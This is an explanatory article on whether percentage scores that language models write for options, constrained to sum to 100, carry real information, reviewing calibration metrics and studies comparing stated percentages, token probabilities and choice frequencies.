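# Percentage scores from language models for ranking options: do they mean anything when they must sum to 100?

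## What percentages that sum to 100 could mean

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. People use assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to compare and score options. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity types, "We can pay for one project this year: a delivery van, a new website or a part-time bookkeeper. Give each a percentage, adding up to 100, for how good a choice it is." The model outputs 50 for the van, 30 for the website and 20 for the bookkeeper, and the treasurer ranks the projects in that order.

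The 50 is a *stated score*, a number that a model writes in its answer when someone asks it to rate or weigh an option. The requirement that the three scores add up to 100 is a *fixed total*. The treasurer never specified what the 50 is a percentage of. At least four interpretations fit the reply, and they support different conclusions about the van.

### Four readings of "50"

The 50 may be the probability that the van is the best of the three projects. Choosing the van would then carry an even chance of passing over a better project. Scores of 50 and 25 would mean that one option is twice as likely as the other to be the best, but they wouldn't show how much better it is. The option most likely to be the best can even be worth less on average. For example, the van might be worth 10 to the charity in the half of cases where it is the best project and nothing in the other half, when no driver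 can be found, while the website is worth 9 in every case. The van is the best project more often, but its average worth is 5 and the website's is 9.

Each percentage could mean the probability that an option is the right one, which requires exactly one option to be right. Companies that sell models for automated decisions describe their numbers this way. TypeSafe AI, for example, tells its customers that the higher an answer's probability, the likelier the answer is to be right. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, cites this claim and tests it on lists with several correct answers, where no cut-off on the probabilities reliably picked out all of them.

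The 50 may instead be a forecast that, if the treasurer asked the model a hundred times to pick a single project, about fifty answers would name the van. A score of 50 against 25 would then mean "chosen twice as often". This describes the model's behaviour, so it helps the charity only as far as the model chooses well.

A score of 50 against 25 means "twice as good" only if the scores are shares of value. The van would then account for half of the three projects' total value. That requires a scale with a natural zero, such as money or weight. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, because the Celsius scale has no natural zero. The van's score would also depend on what else is on the list, since a fourth project's share would come out of the same 100.

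Some published systems define what such shares mean more carefully than others. In a clinic-scheduling method from *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), several copies of a model play different stakeholders. Each scores the importance of the criteria for a good appointment schedule, sees the others' scores and revises its own over several rounds. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores (*normalisation*) gives weights that add up to 1, which help to select a schedule. A criterion with a weight of 0.5 counts twice as much in the deciding sum as one with a weight of 0.25. *QOC DAO* (2025), a scheme for group decisions with AI support, also allows weights on criteria that sum to 100 as "percentage influence", but it scores every option from 0 to 100 on each criterion with no fixed total. A voting procedure in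 *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) is closer to the treasurer's request. Each model must distribute 10 points among three proposed solutions, but the prompt doesn't define what a point measures.

The percentages could also mean the share of people who would pick each option, as they do in survey research. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked models how a particular social group would answer questions such as "How much do you trust vaccines?". The models reply with a list like 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 for four possible answers, which is compared with real survey responses. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also uses distributions that models write out. In the charity example, the 50 would mean that half of the members want the van. An option with 50 would have twice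 as many supporters as an option with 25, regardless of how strongly they felt.

The four readings can give very different scores for the same case. Suppose the van is only slightly better than the other two projects, but the difference is clear enough that people and the model would always pick it. The right scores are then about 34, 33 and 33 if they are shares of value, but 100, 0 and 0 on the other three readings.

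### How a model comes to write "50"

A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and numbers. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Van:" in the answer to the treasurer, the model might give the token "50" a probability of 0.6, "45" a probability of 0.2 and "40" a probability of 0.1. (Some models split numbers into digits and would write the 5 first.) If the software draws "50", the reader sees 50%, but the token's probability was 60%, and nothing in the procedure links the two figures. The model then scores the website with the 50 already in the text, and by the time it reaches the bookkeeper, only 20 of the 100 points are left.

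Language models also tend to write round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, studied *stated confidence*, the probability a model writes down that its answer is correct (many papers call it verbalized confidence). On a task about life expectancy, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, as were 61.1% of those from models that reason at length before answering. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined were such round values.

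The treasurer could also get a number for the van from *token probability*, by asking the model to name only one project and using software to record the probability that the model assigns to "van" as its next token, or piece of text. If an option's name takes several tokens, the software multiplies the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. The result is still the probability of a phrase, not of an option. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a patient record. One prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while a rewording with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean the same thing and their probabilities still sum to 0.60.

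*Choice frequency* is simpler to explain: ask the same question many times in fresh conversations and count how often the model picks each option. For a one-word answer without prior reasoning, the counts should approach the token probabilities, provided that the software samples from them unaltered. Often it does not. A setting called temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the distribution according to

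$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l/T)}$$

where $z_j$ is the model's internal score for option j. Say that the three projects have token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.2 raises each of them to the fifth power and rescales the results, which gives 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The model would then name the van in about 92 answers out of 100, with the same internal scores as before.

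A pilot experiment in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a wider gap using 300 airports as possible travel destinations. The model chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate requests for one destination at T = 0.2, but the distribution it wrote out in one reply was spread over many airports. Its single choices stayed heavily concentrated at T = 1.0, so low temperature cannot be the whole explanation.

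Which of these numbers is more reliable depends on the task. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) used a biased coin with a known chance of heads. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far off, while the chances it wrote out were much closer. Michael and colleagues found only a small advantage for stated confidence over token probability in three models. They warn that the comparison is uneven because a model that has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning will give C a very high token probability. Dixon found the opposite ranking in two models, with probabilities derived from phrases beating printed percentages. But Dixon had first grouped the phrases by meaning and fitted them to known answers, a correction that raw token probabilities do not get.

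Since September 2026 several companies have sold *decision models*, which return numbers directly instead of writing them out as text. TypeSafe's model Jev takes in text and returns figures, including a probability distribution across all the options of a multiple-choice question (Willison, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, 2026). OpenAI followed with its own product, which *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends for small, frequent decisions such as where to route a request. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes decision models with the formula above, so their outputs sum to 1 by construction. A chat model's percentages sum to 100 only if the model follows the instruction, and in the study by Michael and colleagues, the researchers normalised the figures when models missed the total. Results about decision models therefore apply to probabilities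 over options in general, but only by analogy to percentages that a chat model writes out.

### Order and distance

Scores are *ordinal* if they give only the order of the options, and *cardinal* if they also show how far apart the options are. For a treasurer who will fund only the top project, 50/30/20 leads to the same decision as 90/9/1 or 35/33/32. The gaps between the scores matter if the treasurer has to split the money between projects, or if the website is cheaper than the van and the treasurer has to decide whether it is nearly as good.

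A model can rank options correctly but give them badly wrong percentages. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 100 problems, each with four labels whose exact probabilities could be calculated from the counts provided. Jev ranked the most likely label first in all 100, but gave it an average probability of 89.35%, when the true average was 35.60%. Four language models that reasoned before writing their probabilities were off by less than half a percentage point on average, so it is possible to give accurate written probabilities for these problems. Jev's exaggeration doesn't matter to anyone who needs only the top option, as Duan and colleagues point out, but it affects anyone who averages the probabilities or applies a cut-off.

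Cardinal claims also differ in strength. The claim that the van leads the website by twice as much as the website leads the bookkeeper (20 points against 10) requires a scale whose points are all worth the same. The claim that the van is two and a half times as good as the bookkeeper also requires a natural zero. It is easy to assume equal points by accident. The decision models in *Chinese Decision* (2026) can rate something on ordered levels. The software numbers these levels from 0 upwards and averages the numbers, weighted by probability. With chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for "poor", "fair" and "good", the rating is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The arithmetic treats the step from poor to fair as equal to the step from fair to good, but *Chinese Decision* notes that this does not make the two steps equal in meaning.

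### Consistency and calibration

*Consistency* means that a model's answers to repeated, reworded or logically related questions agree. The treasurer could test it without knowing anything about vans, by asking again tomorrow, listing the bookkeeper first, or asking whether the website is better than the van. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the stated thing is true. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the options to which it gives 80% should turn out to be right. Calibration makes sense only if the 50 is a probability or a forecast of some frequency, and checking it requires something outside the answer to compare against. It is far from obvious what that could be for a question like the charity's.

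A model can be consistent without being calibrated. It might give the van 90 however the question is worded and whenever it is asked, and give 90 just as consistently to its favourites in a thousand similar questions, even though half of those favourites turn out badly.

Scores can also be well calibrated but change from one run to the next. Suppose 100 of 200 proposals are good. The model gives each good proposal a 70 seven times out of ten and a 30 otherwise, and does the opposite for each bad one. In a typical round, 100 proposals get a 70, of which 70 are good, and the other 100 get a 30, of which 30 are good, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet each score has a 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 chance of changing in a second round, so about 84 of the 200 would change, which is a reasonable concern for a treasurer who has one proposal and gets one answer.

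### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the N answers fall in bin m, $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction of them that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives its top option 80% in 60 answers, of which 42 are right (70%), and 50% in 40 answers, of which 24 are right (60%). Both groups miss by 10 points, and the ECE is 0.10. Because the misses run in opposite directions, a comparison of overall averages would hide them: 68% confidence against 66% accuracy. That simpler difference measures overconfidence, which Michael and colleagues report separately. Their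 eleven models stated 88% on average for their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time.

In this usual form, ECE uses only the top option's score, so it ignores the website's 30 and the bookkeeper's 20. A model with a low ECE can also often be wrong. On Duan and colleagues' benchmark, a small decision model called Kev-0.8B had an ECE of 0.043 and answered half of the questions correctly, while Jev had a slightly worse ECE of 0.053 and answered 78% correctly.

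*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores. Husain and Saha's *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026) describes an imaginary model that checks logs of an AI agent's work for faults and scores every faulty log 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. Its AUROC would be 1, but the usual cut-off of 0.50 would miss every faulty log. AUROC also normally compares answers to different questions, so a high value does not show that the van belongs above the website.

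The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what turned out true, and it covers all the options at once. In the form that Duan and colleagues use, the option that turned out right counts as 1 and the others as 0, and one adds up the squared differences. If the van proves to be the best project, 50/30/20 scores

$$(0.5-1)^2 + (0.3-0)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$$

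Lower is better. An equal split scores $(1/3-1)^2 + (1/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 \approx 0.67$ whichever project wins, so the treasurer's answer did better than a shrug. Had the website won, 50/30/20 would have scored 0.78, and with the bookkeeper 0.98. If the true chances really are 50, 30 and 20, the average comes to 0.62, only a little below the equal split. An answer of 90/5/5 would rank the van first as well, but under the same true chances it would average about 0.87, clearly worse than giving every project a third. (Some papers score a single outcome or divide by the number of options, and their figures are not comparable with these.)

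Real models can rank differently on these measures. On the same benchmark, the general-purpose GPT-6 Luna, which wrote out its probabilities, answered 80.9% of questions correctly, against 78.4% for Jev. But Jev had the better ECE (0.053 against 0.116) and a slightly better Brier score (0.287 against 0.297).

### Three views

Some researchers hold that stated percentages are informative about the options because they track what is right or better often enough to be useful. Others object that a percentage is text the model composes to fit the request, and that it does not express the model's preferences. Others recommend ranking options by *pairwise comparisons*, in which the model picks the better of two options, instead of by stated percentages.

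## The case that the percentages carry information

Supporters of stated percentages argue that the numbers improve when a model has to compare all the options. A model that answers "the van, 95% sure" has scored only one project. If asked for percentages across all three, it must also score the website and the bookkeeper. The approach has a precedent in psychology, where researchers have asked people to consider the opposite of what they believe as a way of correcting their judgments.

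### One number, two guesses or a whole distribution

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that training on human feedback can worsen the calibration of a model's token probabilities, and that the confidence the model writes out can be better calibrated than those probabilities. In the same study, asking GPT-4 for four guesses at once, each with a probability, gave a lower expected calibration error than asking for one guess on two sets of questions but a higher error on a third, according to Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100%, usually on round numbers, and that asking for several guesses reduced the calibration error.

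Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, extended the approach from a few guesses to the full list of possible answers. They compared three prompts, all of which tell the model to reason step by step first. The first asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The second asks for the two best guesses and the probability that each is correct. The third asks for all possible answers with probabilities that must sum to 1, and the most probable answer counts as the model's choice. All three ask how confident the model is in answers to questions that have a right answer, which is not quite what the treasurer asked for.

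One of the test questions, about advertising rules, has nine possible answers. With the first prompt, the model gave its chosen answer 0.98. With the second, it gave the same answer 0.95 and the runner-up 0.35, although only one could be right. With the third, it chose the same answer but gave it only 0.60. In its written reasoning for the third prompt, the model put 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 on the four strongest answers and tried 0.05 on each of the other five. That made 1.15, so it cut those five to 0.02 each. In this case, fixing the sum changed only the weakest options' scores. The leading score was already lower than with the other two prompts when the model first wrote out scores for the list.

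Wang and colleagues ran the prompts on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA cover medicine, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. They also used two sets of open-ended questions: HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which asks for a diagnosis. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first three rows below give GPT-4.1's averages for the three prompts, and the last two come from a further experiment on the fixed total.

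| What GPT-4.1 had to write | Brier, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | Brier, open questions | AUROC, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.288 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses | 0.197 | 0.734 | 0.240 | 0.705 |
| Full distribution summing to 1 | 0.163 | 0.760 | 0.210 | 0.718 |
| Full list, no fixed total | 0.236 | 0.680 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| Full list, no fixed total, rescaled by software | 0.159 | 0.750 | 0.223 | 0.674 |

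These Brier scores cover only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The share of correct answers hardly differed between the three prompts (71% to 72% on multiple choice), so the better Brier scores did not come with less accurate answers. The other three models in the main comparison also had their best Brier scores with the full distribution.

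Most of GPT-4.1's gain on multiple choice came from MedXpertQA, where its Brier score fell from 0.559 to 0.309. On MedQA, where it was right 94% of the time, its Brier score barely changed (0.059 to 0.056). The gain may not show that the percentages carry information, because almost any change that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence will make it look better on hard questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model that states its overall accuracy next to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. GPT-4.1 got 40% of the MedXpertQA questions right with the distribution prompt. If it had stated 40% for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is better than the 0.309 it achieved.

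AUROC cannot be improved this way because it depends only on the order of the scores. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760 on multiple choice, so its scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670 while its Brier score fell from 0.426 to 0.247, so most of the small model's improvement came from becoming less overconfident.

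Wang and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that tells the model to consider alternative approaches and list its uncertainties, but still asks for one confidence score. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.297, no better than with the short prompt (0.291) and much worse than with the distribution prompt (0.208). The score improved only when the model had to put numbers on the alternatives.

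The treasurer would read all three percentages, but most of these results concern only the top one. For Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues also computed the version of the Brier score that covers every option and runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. It was 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro and 1.190 on MedXpertQA. An equal split among n options scores 1 − 1/n, which is at least 0.5 and below 1. The model's full lists were therefore better than an equal split on MedQA and MMLU-Pro, but worse on MedXpertQA, the hardest set.

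### Is it the reasoning or the arithmetic?

A fixed total might help because it changes how the model reasons about the options, or only because it shrinks the scores, which software could do afterwards by normalising them. Wang and colleagues preferred to have the model do this because they thought mechanical division could give odd results. They tested the effect of the fixed total by removing only that requirement from the prompt, so the model still had to list and score all the answers.

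Without the fixed total, GPT-4.1's Brier score on multiple choice rose from 0.163 to 0.236, which erased most of the gain over a single confidence score, so listing the alternatives was not enough on its own. When software rescaled these unconstrained scores to a fixed total, the Brier score fell to 0.159, about level with the model's own distribution, and the AUROC recovered from 0.680 to 0.750. Rescaling keeps the order of the options within a question but can change the order between questions, because a score of 0.9 shrinks a lot if the other options also scored highly and very little if they scored near zero. It therefore uses information that was already in the unconstrained scores about how strong the other options were.

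The average of 0.159 combines results that differ by dataset. Software did better on MedXpertQA (0.244 against 0.309) and worse on MMLU-Pro (0.167 against 0.124) and MedQA (0.065 against 0.056). Wang and colleagues explain that models give many options similar scores when a question is very hard. If a model writes 80, 70, 60 and 50, dividing by their total gives 31, 27, 23 and 19, and a top score of 31% suits a test on which the model is usually wrong. On easier questions, the same flattening makes the results worse. On open questions, rescaling lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC to 0.674, against 0.718 for the model's own distribution and 0.733 for the free scores, so the division lost some of the information about which answers to trust.

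Arithmetic is therefore enough to explain the benefit on hard multiple-choice questions. It does not explain the results on the open questions or on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4.1 also answered more questions correctly when its scores had to sum to 100 (80.2% against 77.4%). In both cases, the requirement seems to change what the model writes before it gives its scores, as supporters predict.

A later experiment, closer to the treasurer's request, found smaller errors when software made the percentages add up to 100 than when the models had to do it themselves. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems with three options, exactly one of which had to be true, and with probabilities that could be calculated. The models missed the true probabilities by 8.67 points on average when their percentages had to add up to 100,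 and by 7.40 points when they scored the options together without that constraint and software rescaled the results. That difference was only just statistically significant. Scoring each option in a separate conversation gave an error of 6.96 points, which was not reliably different from 7.40.

Still, the percentages with a fixed total were informative. They put the right option first in 78% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The two methods without a fixed total reached 82% and 80%, but the experiment was too small to confirm that they were better at this.

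On open questions, the model must also be able to assign probability to answers it has not listed, so the distribution prompt always includes "None of the above". Removing that option worsened Qwen3-4B's Brier score on open questions from 0.333 to 0.476, because the model had to divide all the probability among the few answers it had listed. GPT-4.1, which listed the right answer more often, worsened less (0.210 to 0.226). On HotpotQA, both models tended to list more alternatives and put more probability on "None of the above" when they were less confident in their top answer, though these amounts jumped sharply in places.

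### What training adds, and where the distribution did worse

Prompts only reveal what a model does with an unfamiliar request. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and software adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96. A wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.64, but with a confidence of 0.1 it loses only 0.01. Any distribution that failed to sum to 1 received −1.

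Training improved all three methods and narrowed the gap between them. After training, Qwen3-4B's Brier scores on multiple choice were 0.340 for a single confidence, 0.283 for two guesses and 0.228 for the full distribution. The three methods scored almost the same on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions for the open tasks (0.156, 0.160 and 0.147). The difference stayed large on MedCaseReasoning, on which the model had not trained (0.421, 0.265 and 0.230). A model can apparently learn to state a single confidence well through training with feedback, and the full distribution helps most where the model has had no such training.

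One model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base often gave several candidates the same score. Wang and colleagues suspect that these ties made it miss some correct answers, since a tie for the top score doesn't identify a single best option.

The distribution clearly failed on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Without training, Qwen3-4B got 73.4% right when it gave one answer with a confidence, but 67.0% when it had to write a distribution, and its Brier score worsened from 0.240 to 0.298. A mathematical derivation usually leads to one result, so the model has few serious alternatives to compare, and searching for them seems to hurt its performance. Training on other mathematics problems reversed the decline, raising accuracy to 74.0% and improving the Brier score to 0.201.

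Asking for a full distribution also worked less well on easy questions. On MedQA, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger of the two main Qwen3 models had slightly better Brier scores with the two-guess prompt than with the full distribution. Baichuan-M2, a model specialised in medicine, did best with a single confidence (0.130 against 0.161). When a model is nearly always right, asking it to spread probability across the options can make it too cautious.

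### Weights on five estimates

If stated weights are informative, they should also be useful when a model has to weigh its own guesses. Jhang tested this with everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that inference. Each test item has a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and two extra sentences written by people, one that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. The correct direction of each change is therefore known, although nobody has measured the correct probabilities.

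In Jhang's tests, the probabilities that models wrote responded to evidence. The tests covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. In separate conversations, the models gave the probability of a statement with and without an extra sentence of evidence. When they wrote a single probability, it moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the configuration. It usually moved less when the same sentence began with "Someone said that", which is a sensible response to hearsay, although more answers also moved the wrong way.

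In the other format, the models wrote five estimates of the same probability and gave each a weight for how likely it was. The weights had to sum to 1. They apply to rival guesses about one statement, not to different options. Jhang compared three ways of reading the answers: the estimate with the largest weight, the weighted average, and a plain average that ignores the weights. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the top-weighted estimate moved furthest in the right direction, followed by the weighted average and then the plain average. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the three readings moved by about 27.6, 24.1 and 19.9 points.

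In one item, the extra sentence places a woman with a computer at a counter in an Apple store, which should make the statement about her less likely. A smaller Gemma model put a weight of 0.40 on an estimate of 15%, which fits a display computer, and smaller weights on 35% and 55%, which fit a customer who has brought in her own laptop for repair. After the extra sentence, the model's weighted average correctly fell from 49.6% to 32.5%, but the unweighted average rose from 20% to 37% because it counted the less likely stories as much as the main one.

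If the models had scattered their weights over the five estimates at random, the weighted and plain averages would have moved equally far on average, and the weighted one would have come out ahead in about half of the configurations. The chance of 14 or more heads in 15 independent coin tosses is about 1 in 2,000. The real odds are less extreme because the configurations are not independent: they share test items, and some share a model. Even so, the pattern suggests that the models tend to put more weight on the estimates that follow the evidence. The exception, the small model OLMo-2-7B, fits this explanation because its weights came close to summing to 1 in fewer than 30% of its answers.

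The evidence has weaknesses. Jhang thought of this comparison only after seeing the results. The gaps were also small in some of the strongest models, whose five estimates lay close together (0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5). In 14 of the 15 configurations, the weighted average moved less than the single probability the same model gave when asked directly. The correct size of the movement is unknown, so the smaller movement could be either lost sensitivity or healthy caution.

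### When more estimates made the answers worse

Jhang's later study used tasks that can distinguish these two, and the results differed between models. One task measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Jhang's index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves in full proportion to it. When the models gave five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

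In another task, Jhang told the model that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100%. The five-estimate format moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer. Jhang had fixed 45 tests in advance, along with how large an effect had to be to matter in practice. Only the harmful effect on gpt-oss-120b was clearly larger than that.

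A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B again, tested the effect of requesting several estimates separately from the effect of requesting weights. Each problem had an exact answer, a probability that follows from a base rate and the reliability of some evidence. When the models gave a single direct estimate, they missed the answer by 5.1 points on average. The error was 7.8 points with five estimates without weights and 10.5 with five weighted estimates. It was only 0.8 points when the models did a short calculation before giving a single estimate.

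The weights themselves were nearly useless here, since ignoring them in the answers that contained them changed the error by only 0.05 points. But in the trial runs of the main study, which used similar problems in a more structured form, the weighted average was more accurate than the plain average in all six configurations. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the error was 0.9 points with the weights and 5.9 without them. Whether a model gives more weight to its better guesses seems to depend on the task and the model.

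These results show that more comparison does not always yield better numbers. When the model can calculate the answer, a few lines of working are better than any number of weighted guesses. But the results do not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because five guesses at one probability need not be mutually exclusive, unlike the answers to a multiple-choice question.

### Questions without an answer key

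All of this evidence comes from tasks where the model's output could be checked. Wang and colleagues had the correct answers, and Jhang had exact probabilities or at least the direction in which a probability should move. The charity's question may have neither, because two charities with the same budget and facts could reasonably choose differently if one cares more about deliveries and the other about reaching new donors.

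Part of the choice is factual, such as whether the charity can find a driver, and the evidence applies most directly to percentages for such claims. The treasurer could also use Jhang's method and tell the model that the only driver has just quit, which should lower the van's score. A drop would show that the score responds to relevant facts, but not whether 50 was a better starting point than 40. Researchers who train models to match human judgments of texts can compare the scores with actual human votes, but the treasurer has no such votes.

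## The case that the percentages are not the model's preferences

Without an answer key, the treasurer could still check whether the percentages match what the model would pick. If the model gives the van 50 and the website 30, it should pick the van more often than the website when it has to name one project. Critics of stated percentages argue that even this match can fail, because picking a project and writing percentages for three projects are separate tasks, and a model can do the second without drawing on whatever drives the first.

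The way a model produces text doesn't force the "50" and the "van" to agree, because they are answers to different prompts. Training might still have given models the ability to report their own tendencies. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for this ability in a simpler setting. They compared the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text with the models' answers to questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. Song and Mahowald found no evidence of this. But they tested knowledge of language rather than preferences, so the critics also need a test in which a model makes choices.

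### Measuring a choice from the inside

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, provide that test, along with a measure of what a model would choose. They start from the point in an answer where the choice becomes clear. If a model writes "I would choose Pampers", the first three words leave the matter open, and the first token of the brand name settles it. Sun and Zhang take the probabilities, at that point, of the tokens that stand for the options and normalise them:

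$$b(j) = \frac{P(j)}{\sum_{k} P(k)}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability of the token for option j, and the sum runs over all the options. If the token for Pampers has a probability of 0.63, the one for Huggies has 0.27, and unrelated tokens share the rest, the result is 0.7 for Pampers and 0.3 for Huggies. Sun and Zhang call this *model belief* but take no position on whether models have beliefs.

It is not obvious that model belief matches choice frequency. One answer may begin "I would choose" and another "Based on the information provided", and the probabilities for the brands can differ after each opening. Sun and Zhang prove that the differences average out. Let G be the text before the deciding token and c the option that the model ends up choosing. Once G is fixed, the software draws the deciding token according to the model's probabilities, so the chance that it draws option j is exactly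 $b(j)$. Averaging over all the openings that the model might write gives

$$\mathbb{E}[b(j)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(c = j \mid G)\bigr] = \Pr(c = j)$$

For example, suppose the model gives Pampers a probability of 0.9 after the opening used in half of its answers, and 0.5 after the opening used in the other half. The average model belief is 0.7, and the model will also choose Pampers in 70% of answers. The proof assumes that the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, at a temperature of 1. At other temperatures the two figures can differ, partly because temperature also changes which openings the model writes.

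Using model belief is faster than counting choices because it shows how close each decision was, as well as which brand won. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, estimating the effect of price to within 10% took 5 answers per price with model belief and 93 with counted choices.

### Diapers at sixteen prices

In the experiment, Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a shopper buying diapers. The prompt described Pampers as soft, with a wetness indicator, and Huggies as snug and good at preventing leaks. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. At each price, they asked the model 1,000 times whether it would buy Pampers, Huggies or neither.

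When Pampers cost less than Huggies, the model almost always chose Pampers. Above 30 cents, Pampers' share mostly fell as its price rose, reaching about half at 34 cents, with small upturns at 35 and 40 cents. Sun and Zhang suggest that round numbers may explain them. The curve based on model belief was almost indistinguishable from the one based on choices, as the proof predicts.

In a parallel study (Appendix F), Sun and Zhang kept the brands, descriptions and prices but asked for percentages. The prompt told the model to say how likely it was to buy Pampers, Huggies or neither, "expressed as percentages that sum to 100%", in a set format. The average figure for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at all 16 prices. At 25 cents, the model gave Pampers less than a 50% chance on average, but bought it nearly every time when it had to choose. The percentages come close to the model's choice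 rates at around 34 cents, but this would happen at some price anyway, because the choice rate falls as the price rises while the percentages barely change.

This is strong evidence for the critics because the prompt specified what the percentages should measure. It asked for the probability of choosing each brand, so the right answer was how often the model chose that brand. Even if the model had reported shares of value instead, the figure for Pampers should have fallen when the price rose by 60%, and it barely moved. Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to put their choice probabilities into words, just as people struggle to say exactly how strong their preferences are. They leave the cause open but conclude that stated percentages cannot simply stand in for what a model believes.

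### How much the diaper study can show

The result comes from one model and one product. Sun and Zhang later repeated their comparison of model belief and counted choices with GPT-5.2, and model belief again needed fewer answers, about one-sixth as many. They do not report repeating the test of stated percentages, so it is unknown whether newer models also give flat figures.

Unlike the choice prompt, the percentage prompt also included this instruction: "Do not just pick one brand; give a probability for every option." Giving 100% to Pampers and 0% to the others would have matched the model's choices at 25 cents, but it looks like just picking one brand. The instruction may have pushed the model towards an even split at every price, which would also flatten the curve. Appendix F has no version of the prompt without this sentence, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from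 a general inability to state choice probabilities.

The prescribed format also required a percentage for buying neither brand, an option the model never chose in 16,000 answers. Any points given to that option came out of the brands' shares. If the model had written 45 for each brand and 10 for neither, Pampers would have scored 45 even though it had half of the points that went to the two brands.

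The choices used as the benchmark also depend on the answer format. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, the choice curve became steeper and stayed near the extremes for longer. They warn researchers not to impose one-word answers merely for convenience. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a similar restriction. It labels two alternatives "1" and "2" so that the first token settles the choice, and treats the normalised probabilities of the two labels as choice probabilities. Those figures describe the model's choices in that format, and the diaper study suggests that free-form answers could yield different ones. However, the choices in both of Sun and Zhang's formats responded to price, while the stated percentages hardly did.

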